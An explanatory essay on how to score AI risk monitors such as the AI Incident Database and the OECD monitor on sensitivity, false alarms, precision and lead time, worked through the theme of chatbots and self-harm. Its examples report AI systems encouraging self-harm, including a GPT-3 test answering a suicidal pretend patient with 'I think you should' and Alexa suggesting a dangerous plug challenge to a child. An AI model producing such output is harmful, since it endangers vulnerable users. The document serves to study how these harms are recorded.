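# Scoring AI Risk Monitors in Retrospect: Sensitivity, False Alarms and the Choice of Gold Standard

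## AI risk monitors and what it means to score them afterwards

An AI risk monitor is an ongoing effort to record harms from artificial intelligence or flag AI risks that may be growing. Some monitors are databases of past incidents, some track how capable AI models are becoming, and others are meant to warn governments before anyone is hurt. Forecasting panels and automated scans of model transcripts also count. All are meant to help the legislators, companies and funders who follow them learn of important risks in time to act. Anyone can check in retrospect whether a monitor did so by comparing what it had published by some past date with the developments that later proved significant.

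### Incident databases

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says the model was aviation, which archives its accidents to avoid repeating them. Anyone may submit a report. Most reports are news articles, though court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures also qualify. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would supply their own incident data. By his account they mostly have not, since a company that records the harms its product caused creates evidence for people who may sue it. The database therefore depends on public information, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that its editors often lack basic facts about the system involved.

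Editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) give them five questions: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard worked.

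The result is an incident ID, a numbered record with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and tags for the developer, the deployer and those harmed. Later articles about the same event are added to the same record. The editors do not decide whether an allegation is true.

The AI Incident Database is a small operation. In July 2026 it listed two incident editors and credited one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents; the next named contributor had 93. The database held a little over 750 incidents in 2024. By mid-November 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1828, which only approximates the total because editors merge duplicates.

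The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor that selects events with almost no human involvement. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes in the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles,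 and judges whether the event belongs with one already in the collection. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

The result is much larger than the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,991 incidents and hazards when its newest entries dated from 29 September 2026, and the OECD's count stood at about 18,935 when the newest were from 10 November. That is 944 more in six weeks, or some 22 a day, if none of the growth came from older material. (The OECD's own description of its method gives about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.)

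### Capability trackers and early warning efforts

A capability tracker follows what AI models can do, whether or not anyone has come to harm. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale. The index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Epoch AI's staff choose the benchmarks, run some of the tests themselves, and take other results from developers and independent leaderboards. They score a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and they set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

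Epoch AI's index gives each model a score, with a release date and a margin of error. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and its o3, released seven months later, scores 147.1. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The index has no alarm level, and Epoch AI cautions that a score means nothing in isolation, so anyone who wants an alert from it has to supply a rule, such as a given change in the slope. Epoch AI also refits the whole scale as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A fair check would need the index as it stood at the time.

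Early warning efforts are aimed at governments and are so far mostly proposals. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) asked the US Congress to set up a channel for reports on dangerous AI capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. "Finders" (company staff, government testers, independent researchers) would report their discoveries to a coordinating office in the Commerce Department. The office would sort the reports and pass them to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to counter the threat, to give them time before the information leaked or became public. It would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle an expected 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them at first from five to ten companies.

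Two proposals from the summer of 2026 go further. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center. She wrote after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model for some weeks over its hacking ability, and she says both sides improvised the rules. Under her plan, companies would report suspicious users and worrying test results, intelligence agencies would share what they know about hostile actors, and cleared staff would combine the two into joint threat assessments, starting with biological risks. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly federal council. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and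 new capabilities. They would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers, with the evidence for and against each, for one White House official who would have to decide what to do next.

Secrecy makes such bodies hard to score. If their warnings are classified, outsiders cannot compare them with what followed. Insiders could, if someone files each assessment with its date and does not alter it afterwards.

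### The two-by-two table

Easterly supports her proposal with famous cases. An FBI memo raised concerns about flight students in Arizona before the attacks of September 2001, engineers worried about the space shuttle Challenger's O-rings in cold weather, and analysts had predicted that a tsunami could overwhelm the defences at Fukushima. But these warnings all came true, and hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. To judge a warning system, one also needs to count false alarms and disasters that nobody warned about.

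All of these fit in a two-by-two table. The rows show whether the monitor flagged a risk theme, and the columns show whether the theme later proved significant. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a monitor could have flagged any of 60 themes by the start of 2024, and that someone looks back at the end of 2026.

| Invented example | Later significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
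| Flagged | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Three measures come straight from the table, and the fourth needs dates as well.

- Sensitivity is the share of significant outcomes that the monitor had flagged beforehand: 7 / (7 + 3), or 70%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of insignificant candidates that the monitor flagged all the same: 14 / (14 + 36), or 28%.
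- Precision is the share of the monitor's alerts that a significant outcome followed: 7 / (7 + 14), or 33%.
- Lead time is the date of the outcome minus the date of the first matching alert. There is one lead time for each of the seven successes. If they were 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 20 months, the median would be 6 months.

People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alerts that turned out to be insignificant. Both count the same 14 themes, but the false alarm rate divides them by the 50 insignificant candidates, which gives 28%, while the share of alerts divides them by the 21 alerts, which gives 67%. A monitor can therefore have a low false alarm rate even when most of its alerts are insignificant.

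Each measure can mislead when read alone. A monitor that flagged all 60 themes would have perfect sensitivity, but also a false alarm rate of 100% and a precision of 17%. One that picked 21 themes at random would on average flag 35% of the significant themes and 35% of the rest. The gap between the invented monitor's 70% sensitivity and its 28% false alarm rate therefore suggests that its selections were better than chance. Median lead time can mislead because it leaves out misses. Without its two latest alerts, which came one and two months ahead, the monitor's median lead time would have risen from 6 months to 9, while its sensitivity would have fallen to 50%.

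Filling in the columns requires a rule, called the gold standard, for which later developments count as significant. The obvious candidates are later action by regulators, major incidents and jumps on benchmarks, and these will sometimes give different results for the same development.

### Events and risk themes

The invented table lists risk themes, meaning kinds of harm or capability, such as apps that undress people in photos. Much of what monitors hold is about specific events, such as the use of one app at one school in a particular week. For a database of events, sensitivity can also mean the share of significant events that it recorded at all. A late entry counts towards that share, even though it is worthless as a warning.

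The AI Incident Database shows that a valuable record of AI harms may come too late to serve as a warning. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident IDs added from May to July 2026. One covers a wrongful arrest in Maryland in which police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead, and it was added nearly five years after the incident date of June 2021. The same batch has a cluster of manipulated political videos from Kosovo, some from the previous autumn, which Atherton found by reading local coverage and working backwards. This is excellent work for a historian of AI harms, since little of that material had reached the international press, but it could not have warned Kosovo's voters in 2025.

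The editors also do not set out to warn. Their guide excludes forecasts and speculative scenarios by default, and a general risk or trend fails the first of its five questions. A hazard that has not yet produced an event can enter only as an "issue", a separate type of record. Atherton sorts each batch of incidents into groups (in that batch, 27 IDs for scams and impersonation and 11 for AI agents and cybersecurity), but he presents these as editorial groupings and says that they do not measure how often the harms occurred. Anyone who later says that the database "flagged" AI agents in July 2026 would be treating a filing category as an alert, probably after learning that agents had become important.

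The OECD monitor is harder to classify because its hazards include statements about the future. On 10 November 2026 it listed a forecast by the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center components. Its entries for 29 September included Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk and a bank's view that a shopping agent from Meta might hurt Apple's revenue. The monitor passes on other people's warnings one news story at a time, without ranking them. A monitor that relays nearly every public worry will have mentioned most things that later matter, but its precision will be low.

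Grouping the monitor's entries by theme brings it closer to giving a real theme warning. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and identifies increasing, intermittent and declining patterns of coverage. A dated statement that a theme is rising can be scored, but it describes the theme's share of media attention, and the harm itself may not follow the same trend.

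### Why counts of incidents show neither measure

Reporters and policymakers mostly see these databases as a rising count of incidents. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, took the AI Incident Database's figures as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. Reports of incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Harm may have grown that fast, but we can't tell from the count, and we can't judge the quality of the database from it either. A count of entries gives us, at most, the total of the top row of the table. Calculating sensitivity also requires the number of events the database missed, and calculating the false alarm rate requires the number of candidates it rightly left out.

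The number also changes for reasons unrelated to harm. One editor accounts for most of the new incidents for which the AI Incident Database names a contributor, so the database's growth depends partly on how he spends his time, as the Kosovo cluster shows. Incidents also vary widely in size. One incident ID covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims, and another covers a single fake picture of a missing dog. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and which could be entered as one incident or as one for each family. AI use is also growing, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held. The OECD notes that incidents have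 fallen as a share of all AI news even while they attract more coverage.

Comparing the two databases by size is no better. The OECD monitor has roughly ten times as many entries, largely because it collects them automatically and also includes hazards. It could still lack events that the smaller database includes, particularly those that only local outlets reported. Checking this would require matching the two lists entry by entry.

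As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluation that scores an AI risk monitor on sensitivity, false alarms, precision and lead time together. Researchers in other fields, especially drug safety, have tested their own warning systems this way. The closest AI equivalent is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which compared eight language models with expert reviewers at sorting reports from the AI Incident Database into categories. The pilot tests whether a model can label past incidents as consistently as a person can, but it does not use the later outcomes needed to count hits and misses.

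## What counts as an alert, an outcome, a match and a lead time

Before filling in the two-by-two table, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an alert, how much a single entry covers, how closely an alert must resemble an outcome to count as a match, and which two dates to use for the lead time. Different choices can give the same monitor very different scores. Chatbots and self-harm are a good worked example because the theme has an early, well-documented case and several official reactions between 2024 and 2026.

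The early case came from Belgium in March 2023. A young father had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app. His widow showed the chat logs to the newspaper La Libre and said that he would still be alive without Eliza, according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 505*, which appears to be its first entry about a death linked to a chatbot.

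Four later developments can serve as outcomes. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company (Tech Justice Law, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*). In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they check their chatbots for harm to children. In October 2025 California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, and in October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Official action has firm dates, though it may not prove that a risk was significant.

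### Alerts

A database entry and a public warning are both dated statements, so both fit the definition of an alert. A scorer should count them separately, though, because an entry may only record an event without warning of more. Incident 505, the Belgian case, records one death and contains no claim that others would follow. The database's monthly newsletter was its closest equivalent to a bulletin. Schwartz and Lam (2023), in *AI Incident Roundup – March '23*, listed new incidents up to number 504, and their April roundup started at 506, so the Belgian case fell between them. The database probably flagged the theme in the spring of 2023 if entries count as alerts, but these two roundups missed it if only bulletins count.

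Vague warnings such as "AI may harm children" are harder to score because they don't specify a kind of system or harm. Almost any bad news about children and software would confirm this one, and nothing could refute it. Editors of the AI Incident Database had a similar problem deciding what to file. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, give examples of headlines that they would not accept as incidents. One was about new risks that AI and deepfakes bring to internet relationships, but it lacked a specific example. Another was about small changes to street signs that can fool machine learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

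Neither headline describes an incident, but the street-sign report would make a good warning because it identifies the kind of system and how it would fail. A scorer could later look for a matching crash. The deepfake headline is too vague for that. A workable rule is to accept a warning only if it names a kind of system, a kind of harm and the people at risk, clearly enough that two independent readers would agree on what would confirm it. If the warning has no deadline, the scorer has to set one, and should use the same one for every warning.

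The scorer also has to decide whose description of an incident counts. In 2020 the French healthcare company Nabla tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on mock medical tasks. The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) reported that when a pretend patient asked whether to kill themselves, the model answered "I think you should". The AI Incident Database holds that article, but the title and description of its own entry on the test, *Incident 287*, are about a model too inconsistent for medical work and don't mention suicide. Editors later downgraded the entry from an incident to an issue.

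It is safer to score only the monitor's own text, not everything in its sources. The article behind the database's 2020 entry contains what could now be read as the first sign of chatbot self-harm, but a reader of the entry at the time would have learned only that GPT-3 was bad at medicine. Crediting the database with a self-harm warning from 2020 therefore seems too generous.

### Units

Entries in the AI Incident Database can cover very different numbers of people. Incident 505 is about one death and draws on seven news reports, while other entries on the same theme stand for thousands of people, or for nobody in particular. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They asked in how many conversations each year a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal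 thoughts or self-harm. A language model read the database entries, selected those that fitted the question, and estimated a minimum and maximum number of harms for each.

The model found two full matches for 2024, with a total of two harms. For 2025 it found 12, with a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

The totals rose at least 5,000-fold in a year, but this should not be read literally as growth in harm, because the matches from the two years were of different kinds. The two from 2024 were individual suicides, while those from 2025 were a mixture. Six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers, so there may have been no victim. The last three were composite stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI on how many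 of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. Mengesha and colleagues trace the whole jump to the OpenAI statement and the persona study. (The 14 and 25 at the end of the two totals presumably come from everything else.) The range is so wide because the model had to estimate how many harms lay behind such general statements, and its high estimate was about 11 times its low one.

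The researchers also searched the OECD's monitor and used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate the true number of harmful conversations. Their results give five different accounts of the same two years.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
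| OECD monitor: separate individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the US | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Removing composite stories and duplicates from the OECD's 77 entries leaves three cases. Duplicates occur because the OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same death can be counted as a new event. For the last row, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By that estimate, the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, although the number that went badly rose.

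To avoid reading too much into small numbers, their program is also supposed to abstain from naming a trend if either year has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database had only two for 2024, so by that rule its entries could not establish a trend on this theme.

A monitor's score should probably count each theme once, as flagged or not flagged, with the number of people harmed recorded in a separate column. That number can help decide whether an outcome was significant, without turning one entry into thousands of successes. Counting entries in the AI Incident Database would not solve the problem, partly because its editors add an incident to an existing record if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same system. McGregor and colleagues call such an incident a "variant". A second death linked to Eliza might therefore leave the number of incidents unchanged.

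Outcomes need a unit as well. Attorneys general filed the 2026 suits in eight state courts on one day, with much the same allegations. A monitor that had flagged chatbot self-harm but missed three other significant outcomes would have a sensitivity of 25% (1 in 4) if the suits count as one outcome, or 73% (8 in 11) if they count as eight. Treating them as one makes sense, since a single warning would have covered them all.

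### Matches

The Belgian case and the Garcia suit involve different companies and countries, and victims of very different ages. Most people would still say that the first was a warning of the second. A matching rule has to state what the two have in common before anyone looks at the scores.

Company and product names are a poor guide for matching incidents. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) point out that a popular model collects incidents from many unrelated uses, while the incident most relevant to a given product may involve another company's model. They describe a method from Trustible, an AI governance firm that sponsors the AI Incident Database. A language model writes a short statement of what each system was for, as someone might have written it before launch, and software then compares the statements by meaning. The method should place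 Chai and Character.AI close together, since people use both to talk to invented characters. ChatGPT is harder to place because its purpose depends on the user. They don't report how often the method finds the right match.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a scheme that a scorer could adopt more or less as it stands. It splits the question into four parts:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm.
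- Risk event: the harm to be counted.
- Timeframe: the period of observation.

An incident that fits every part of a question is a full match, and one that fits only some parts is a partial match. One example is a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a language model's assistance. An adult's death or a teenager's attempt would be a partial match. If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question is probably too narrow.

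Their software differs slightly from their written definition. The language model judges only the subject and the risk event, marking each as true, false or indeterminate. The program counts a partial match only if at least one of the two is indeterminate. An adult's death would not count even as a partial match, because the subject is plainly false. Anyone who borrows the scheme needs to choose between the two definitions. The written one seems better for scoring monitors because it captures near misses, which are worth seeing.

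For the running example, the question might be how many of the people who confide in a chatbot it encourages to harm themselves, or fails to discourage, each year. The Belgian case fits this question, and the four outcomes fit it to different degrees.

| Outcome | System | Harm | People | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia suit | Character.AI | Suicide | A boy of 14 | Full |
| FTC orders | Companion chatbots from seven companies | "Negative impacts" | Children and teenagers | Partial |
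| California law | Companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm | All users, with extra rules for minors | Full |
| Eight state suits | ChatGPT | Self-harm, violence, bad medical advice | Teenagers and adults | Full |

The FTC's announcement is the awkward case because it covers the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers but does not mention suicide or self-harm. An earlier entry in the AI Incident Database, incident 491, may be a better match for it than the Belgian case. That entry is about a lack of protection for minors on the companion app Replika, and Schwartz and Lam listed it in the roundup that just missed Incident 505.

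California's lawmakers were much more specific. Their *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users in distress to crisis services. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves, but they also make claims about delusions and planned shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI says its protections for younger users are better than those of many competitors.

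Small changes to the question would alter these verdicts. If the subject were children, the Belgian case would be only a partial match, because the man was an adult. If it were US users, as in Mengesha and colleagues' own question, the case would again fail on the subject. A looser question would admit more cases. If the risk event were any dangerous suggestion by a talking machine, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 160* would also count. In that incident, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge involving an electrical plug to a ten-year-old girl. The failure was serious, but the girl had asked for something to do and was not confiding in anyone. California's lawmakers similarly excluded from their definition of a companion chatbot stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

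Software can do part of the matching. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, built a program that ranks the incidents in the AI Incident Database by how similar in meaning they are to a given news report. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and held out 475 reports for testing. Given a report's title and text, the program ranked the correct incident in its top three 98% of the time. With the title alone it reached 77%, and a standard keyword search reached 58%.

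Those results are impressive, but the task was easier than scoring a monitor. Every report in the test belonged to some incident in the database, so the test didn't measure whether the program could detect that a report had no match, which a scorer needs to know to count misses. The test also covered only accounts of the same event. The Belgian death and a Californian law are different events that share a theme, and they may have few details in common.

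Mengesha and colleagues tested something closer to theme matching by comparing their language model with human raters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether an entry about chatbots was a full match, kappa averaged 0.81 between the model and the humans and was 0.68 among the humans. The model's high score may not be reliable, because only four people rated the chatbot entries, the model ran once, and one rater agreed with it so perfectly that the researchers suspect the labels had leaked. Perhaps more usefully, the humans agreed well with one another on whether the risk event fitted (0.87) but only moderately on the subject (0.51), so a matching rule should define who counts as a victim in more detail than seems necessary.

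A sensible procedure is to write the question down first, have two people independently judge each pair of alert and outcome, and hide the dates so that they don't favour early alerts. The scorer can then report one result that counts only full matches and another that also counts partial matches. If the two results differ widely, the score depends mostly on the matching rule.

### Lead time

Lead time is the difference between two dates, and even the start date can be uncertain. The AI Incident Database gives 27 March 2023 as the date of Incident 505. One of the articles filed under it places La Libre's story on a Tuesday, which would be 28 March. The OECD's monitor lists the same death under 30 March, in *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023). The AI Incident Database's date is the one assigned to the incident and need not be the day the entry appeared,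 so these dates don't show that it was three days faster than the OECD's monitor.

Lead time should start when outsiders could first read the alert. For Incident 505 that was probably no later than 24 May 2023, when the database's editors posted a roundup starting with Incident 506. The gap between an incident's listed date and its publication can be much larger. Incident 287, the GPT-3 test, is dated 27 October 2020. But McGregor and colleagues wrote in December 2022 that the database had more than doubled that year, to slightly over 400 incidents. If incidents are numbered in the order they were added, the editors added this one in 2022, at least 14 months after its listed date.

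The end dates are mostly firmer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Product Liability Tort Litigation* (Privacy World, 2024) and *Woman: Character.AI Creators Strictly Liable, Negligent In Son's Suicide* (from the legal news service Mealey's, 2024) both date the Garcia complaint to 22 October 2024. But a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family, gives the day as Wednesday, which would be the 23rd. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) confirms 11 September 2025 as the date of the FTC's orders. These dates give the following lead times for the first database entry.

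| Outcome | Date | Days from 27 March 2023 | Days from 24 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia suit | 22 October 2024 | 575 (18.9 months) | 517 |
| California bill introduced | 30 January 2025 | 675 (22.2 months) | 617 |
| FTC orders (partial match) | 11 September 2025 | 899 (29.5 months) | 841 |
| California bill signed | 13 October 2025 | 931 (30.6 months) | 873 |
| Eight state suits | 14 October 2026 | 1,297 (42.6 months) | 1,239 |

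The California law appears twice because a law has several plausible dates. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code* runs from the bill's introduction in January 2025 to July 2027, when companies must begin to file annual reports. The lead time to that last date would be 1,557 days, more than twice the lead time to the bill's introduction. The best date to use seems to be that of the first public step, whether that is the introduction of a bill that later passed, the filing of a suit or the issuing of an order. By then somebody in authority already knew about the problem, so a later alert could not have told them of it.

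The same applies to the state suits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, four months before the other eight states, so a scorer who treats all the state suits as one outcome should measure to Florida's suit, which gives a lead time of 38 to 39 months.

All these lead times come from a single entry. The lead time for the eight states is 722 days longer only because they acted in October 2026, almost two years after Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. A long lead time can therefore mean that the monitor was early or that everyone else was slow. Once the Garcia suit was in the news, it was also a much more prominent warning than anything in a database. It seems fairest to give each theme one lead time, measured to the first outcome that fully matches. Here, that is between 517 and 575 days.

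Even that figure overstates the monitor's lead in two ways. A lawsuit over a death comes after the death, so a warning had less time to help Garcia's son. Also, both databases learned of the Belgian case from the press. Chai's co-founder told Vice that the company had started work on a crisis message as soon as it heard about the death, and a Belgian minister responded publicly to La Libre's story. For anyone who followed the Belgian news, the databases' lead was zero or slightly negative. A stricter test would measure how long before the first press report the monitor issued its alert.

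Lead time calculations should also include outcomes that the monitor never flagged. The median lead time of the invented monitor from the two-by-two table rose when it lost its two latest alerts, because the median left out misses. If each miss counts as zero, the median over all ten outcomes is 3 months, and losing those two alerts correctly lowers it to 2. If more than half the outcomes are misses, the median is zero, which is a fair description of such a monitor.

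Finally, lead time normally runs from the earliest matching alert, so a monitor can lengthen its average lead time by issuing more alerts, even if they are uninformative. Suppose a monitor publishes n alerts on random days during the 48 months before an outcome. The expected lead time of the earliest is 48 × n / (n + 1) months, which gives 24 months for one alert, 36 for three and 44 for eleven.

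Loose matching makes this worse because it adds more old alerts to choose from, so the monitor with the loosest matching rule would appear to give the earliest warning. With the Belgian case as the first alert, the lead time to the Garcia suit is at most 575 days. If the GPT-3 test also counts, and lead time is measured from its incident date, the figure becomes 1,456 days. In December 2019, The Washington Times (2019) reported that Alexa had answered a question about the heartbeat by suggesting that the user kill themselves. If a monitor had recorded that at the time, and a scorer accepted it as a match, the lead time would be 1,762 days, or nearly five years.

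It helps to fix in advance how old an alert may be. With a limit of 24 months, Incident 505 would count as a warning of the Garcia suit and of the California bill's introduction, but the FTC's orders and the state suits would need a more recent alert. It also helps to shuffle the dates of the monitor's alerts many times and recalculate the lead time after each shuffle. If the real dates give no better lead time than the shuffled ones, the monitor's lead time comes from how much it publishes.

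## Sensitivity when nobody has the full list of events

Scorers can easily count the significant events that a database recorded, but they cannot count the ones it missed because nobody has a complete list of the harms that AI has caused. They must therefore estimate the total, and it is easy to choose a method that leaves out every harm the public never heard about.

### The reporting funnel

Mengesha and colleagues compare the route into a public incident database to a funnel with six filters, all of which an event must pass.

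- Detection: the harm happens and somebody is able to notice it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound across filters. The pass rates below are invented, and each is a share of the events that passed the previous filter.

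| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 40% |
| Attribution | 95% | 25% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 20% |
| Capture | 90% | 50% |
| Scope | 95% | 80% |
| All six | 77% | 0.4% |

The database would record about 770 out of 1,000 fatal crashes but only 4 out of 1,000 unfair refusals. No single filter stops more than 80% of the refusals, so someone who looked at only one stage might not suspect that nearly all of them go unrecorded. A harm that passed each filter 80% of the time would still reach the database in only 26% of cases.

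A scorer also has to say which events the sensitivity is a share of. The database's editors influence only capture and scope. In the example, they record a respectable 40% of the refusals that somebody reported (50% × 80%), but only 0.4% of all refusals. If they found every published report, their share of all refusals would rise only to 0.8%.

Slow, thinly spread harms tend to be the first to go missing from lists of events. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, used outside the English-speaking world, that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees one refusal, nobody has the money to pursue the matter, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. Other victims know they were harmed but don't know that AI was involved. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned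 AI. About 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, so the true share involving AI is probably higher. A person who fell for a fake video has no reason to mention AI unless they later learn that the video was fake.

Records are incomplete where nobody is required to keep count. State and local police do most of the facial recognition searches in American policing, but there is no national inventory of them. Mengesha and colleagues had ten documented cases, up to 2024, of wrongful arrests that followed a false match. The best figure they could find for searches was about 60,000, for seven federal agencies over several years. They judged the two numbers too far apart to support an estimate.

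Many harms that do leave a record are never reported. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of American victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Companies also report selectively. In Verizon's data on attacks against large financial firms, 96% of the incidents in the year to October 2025 were confirmed data breaches, compared with about a third across the whole financial sector. This is probably because large firms must disclose breaches, but they deal with failed attacks privately. A database that relied on such reports would leave out most near misses.

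Which incidents get recorded depends on who is reading the news and which news they read. By the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. The OECD's monitor scans far more news, but what it records still depends on what the press covers. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found that the monitor's entries about workers clustered in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage.

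Ledford also found that an incident can pass all six filters and still be hard to find in the database. The AI Incident Database had no label for harm to workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, read the results, and identified 57 relevant incidents. The term "scheduling" matched six incidents, all of them relevant, but these were only 11% of the 57. "Compensation" matched 33, and two thirds of those were irrelevant. A scorer who searches carelessly will record misses for incidents that are in the database.

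Events that reach a database tend to be sudden and dramatic, with an English-speaking victim who complains and an obvious link to AI. The same database can therefore have high sensitivity for fatal crashes and almost none for unfair lending. It seems better to report sensitivity for each theme than an average across themes, since the average would mostly depend on how many themes of each kind the scorer included.

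### Vehicle crashes as a near-complete list

The simplest way to get a denominator is to find a list of events that somebody else was required to keep, but for most AI harms there isn't one. The EU's AI Act and California's law on the most advanced models both require some incident reports, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither requires officials to publish them. Vehicles are the main exception. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report crashes, and it publishes the reports every month.

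The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. A crash falls under the order only if it happened on a public road and the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. An amendment in force since 16 June 2025 narrowed the rules, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current ones.

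| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | Monthly report, with limits | No report |

Under the limits in the last row, a company reports minor damage only if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit the other one. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, objected to the changes for driver assistance, under which a crash no longer counts if its only consequence is a tow.

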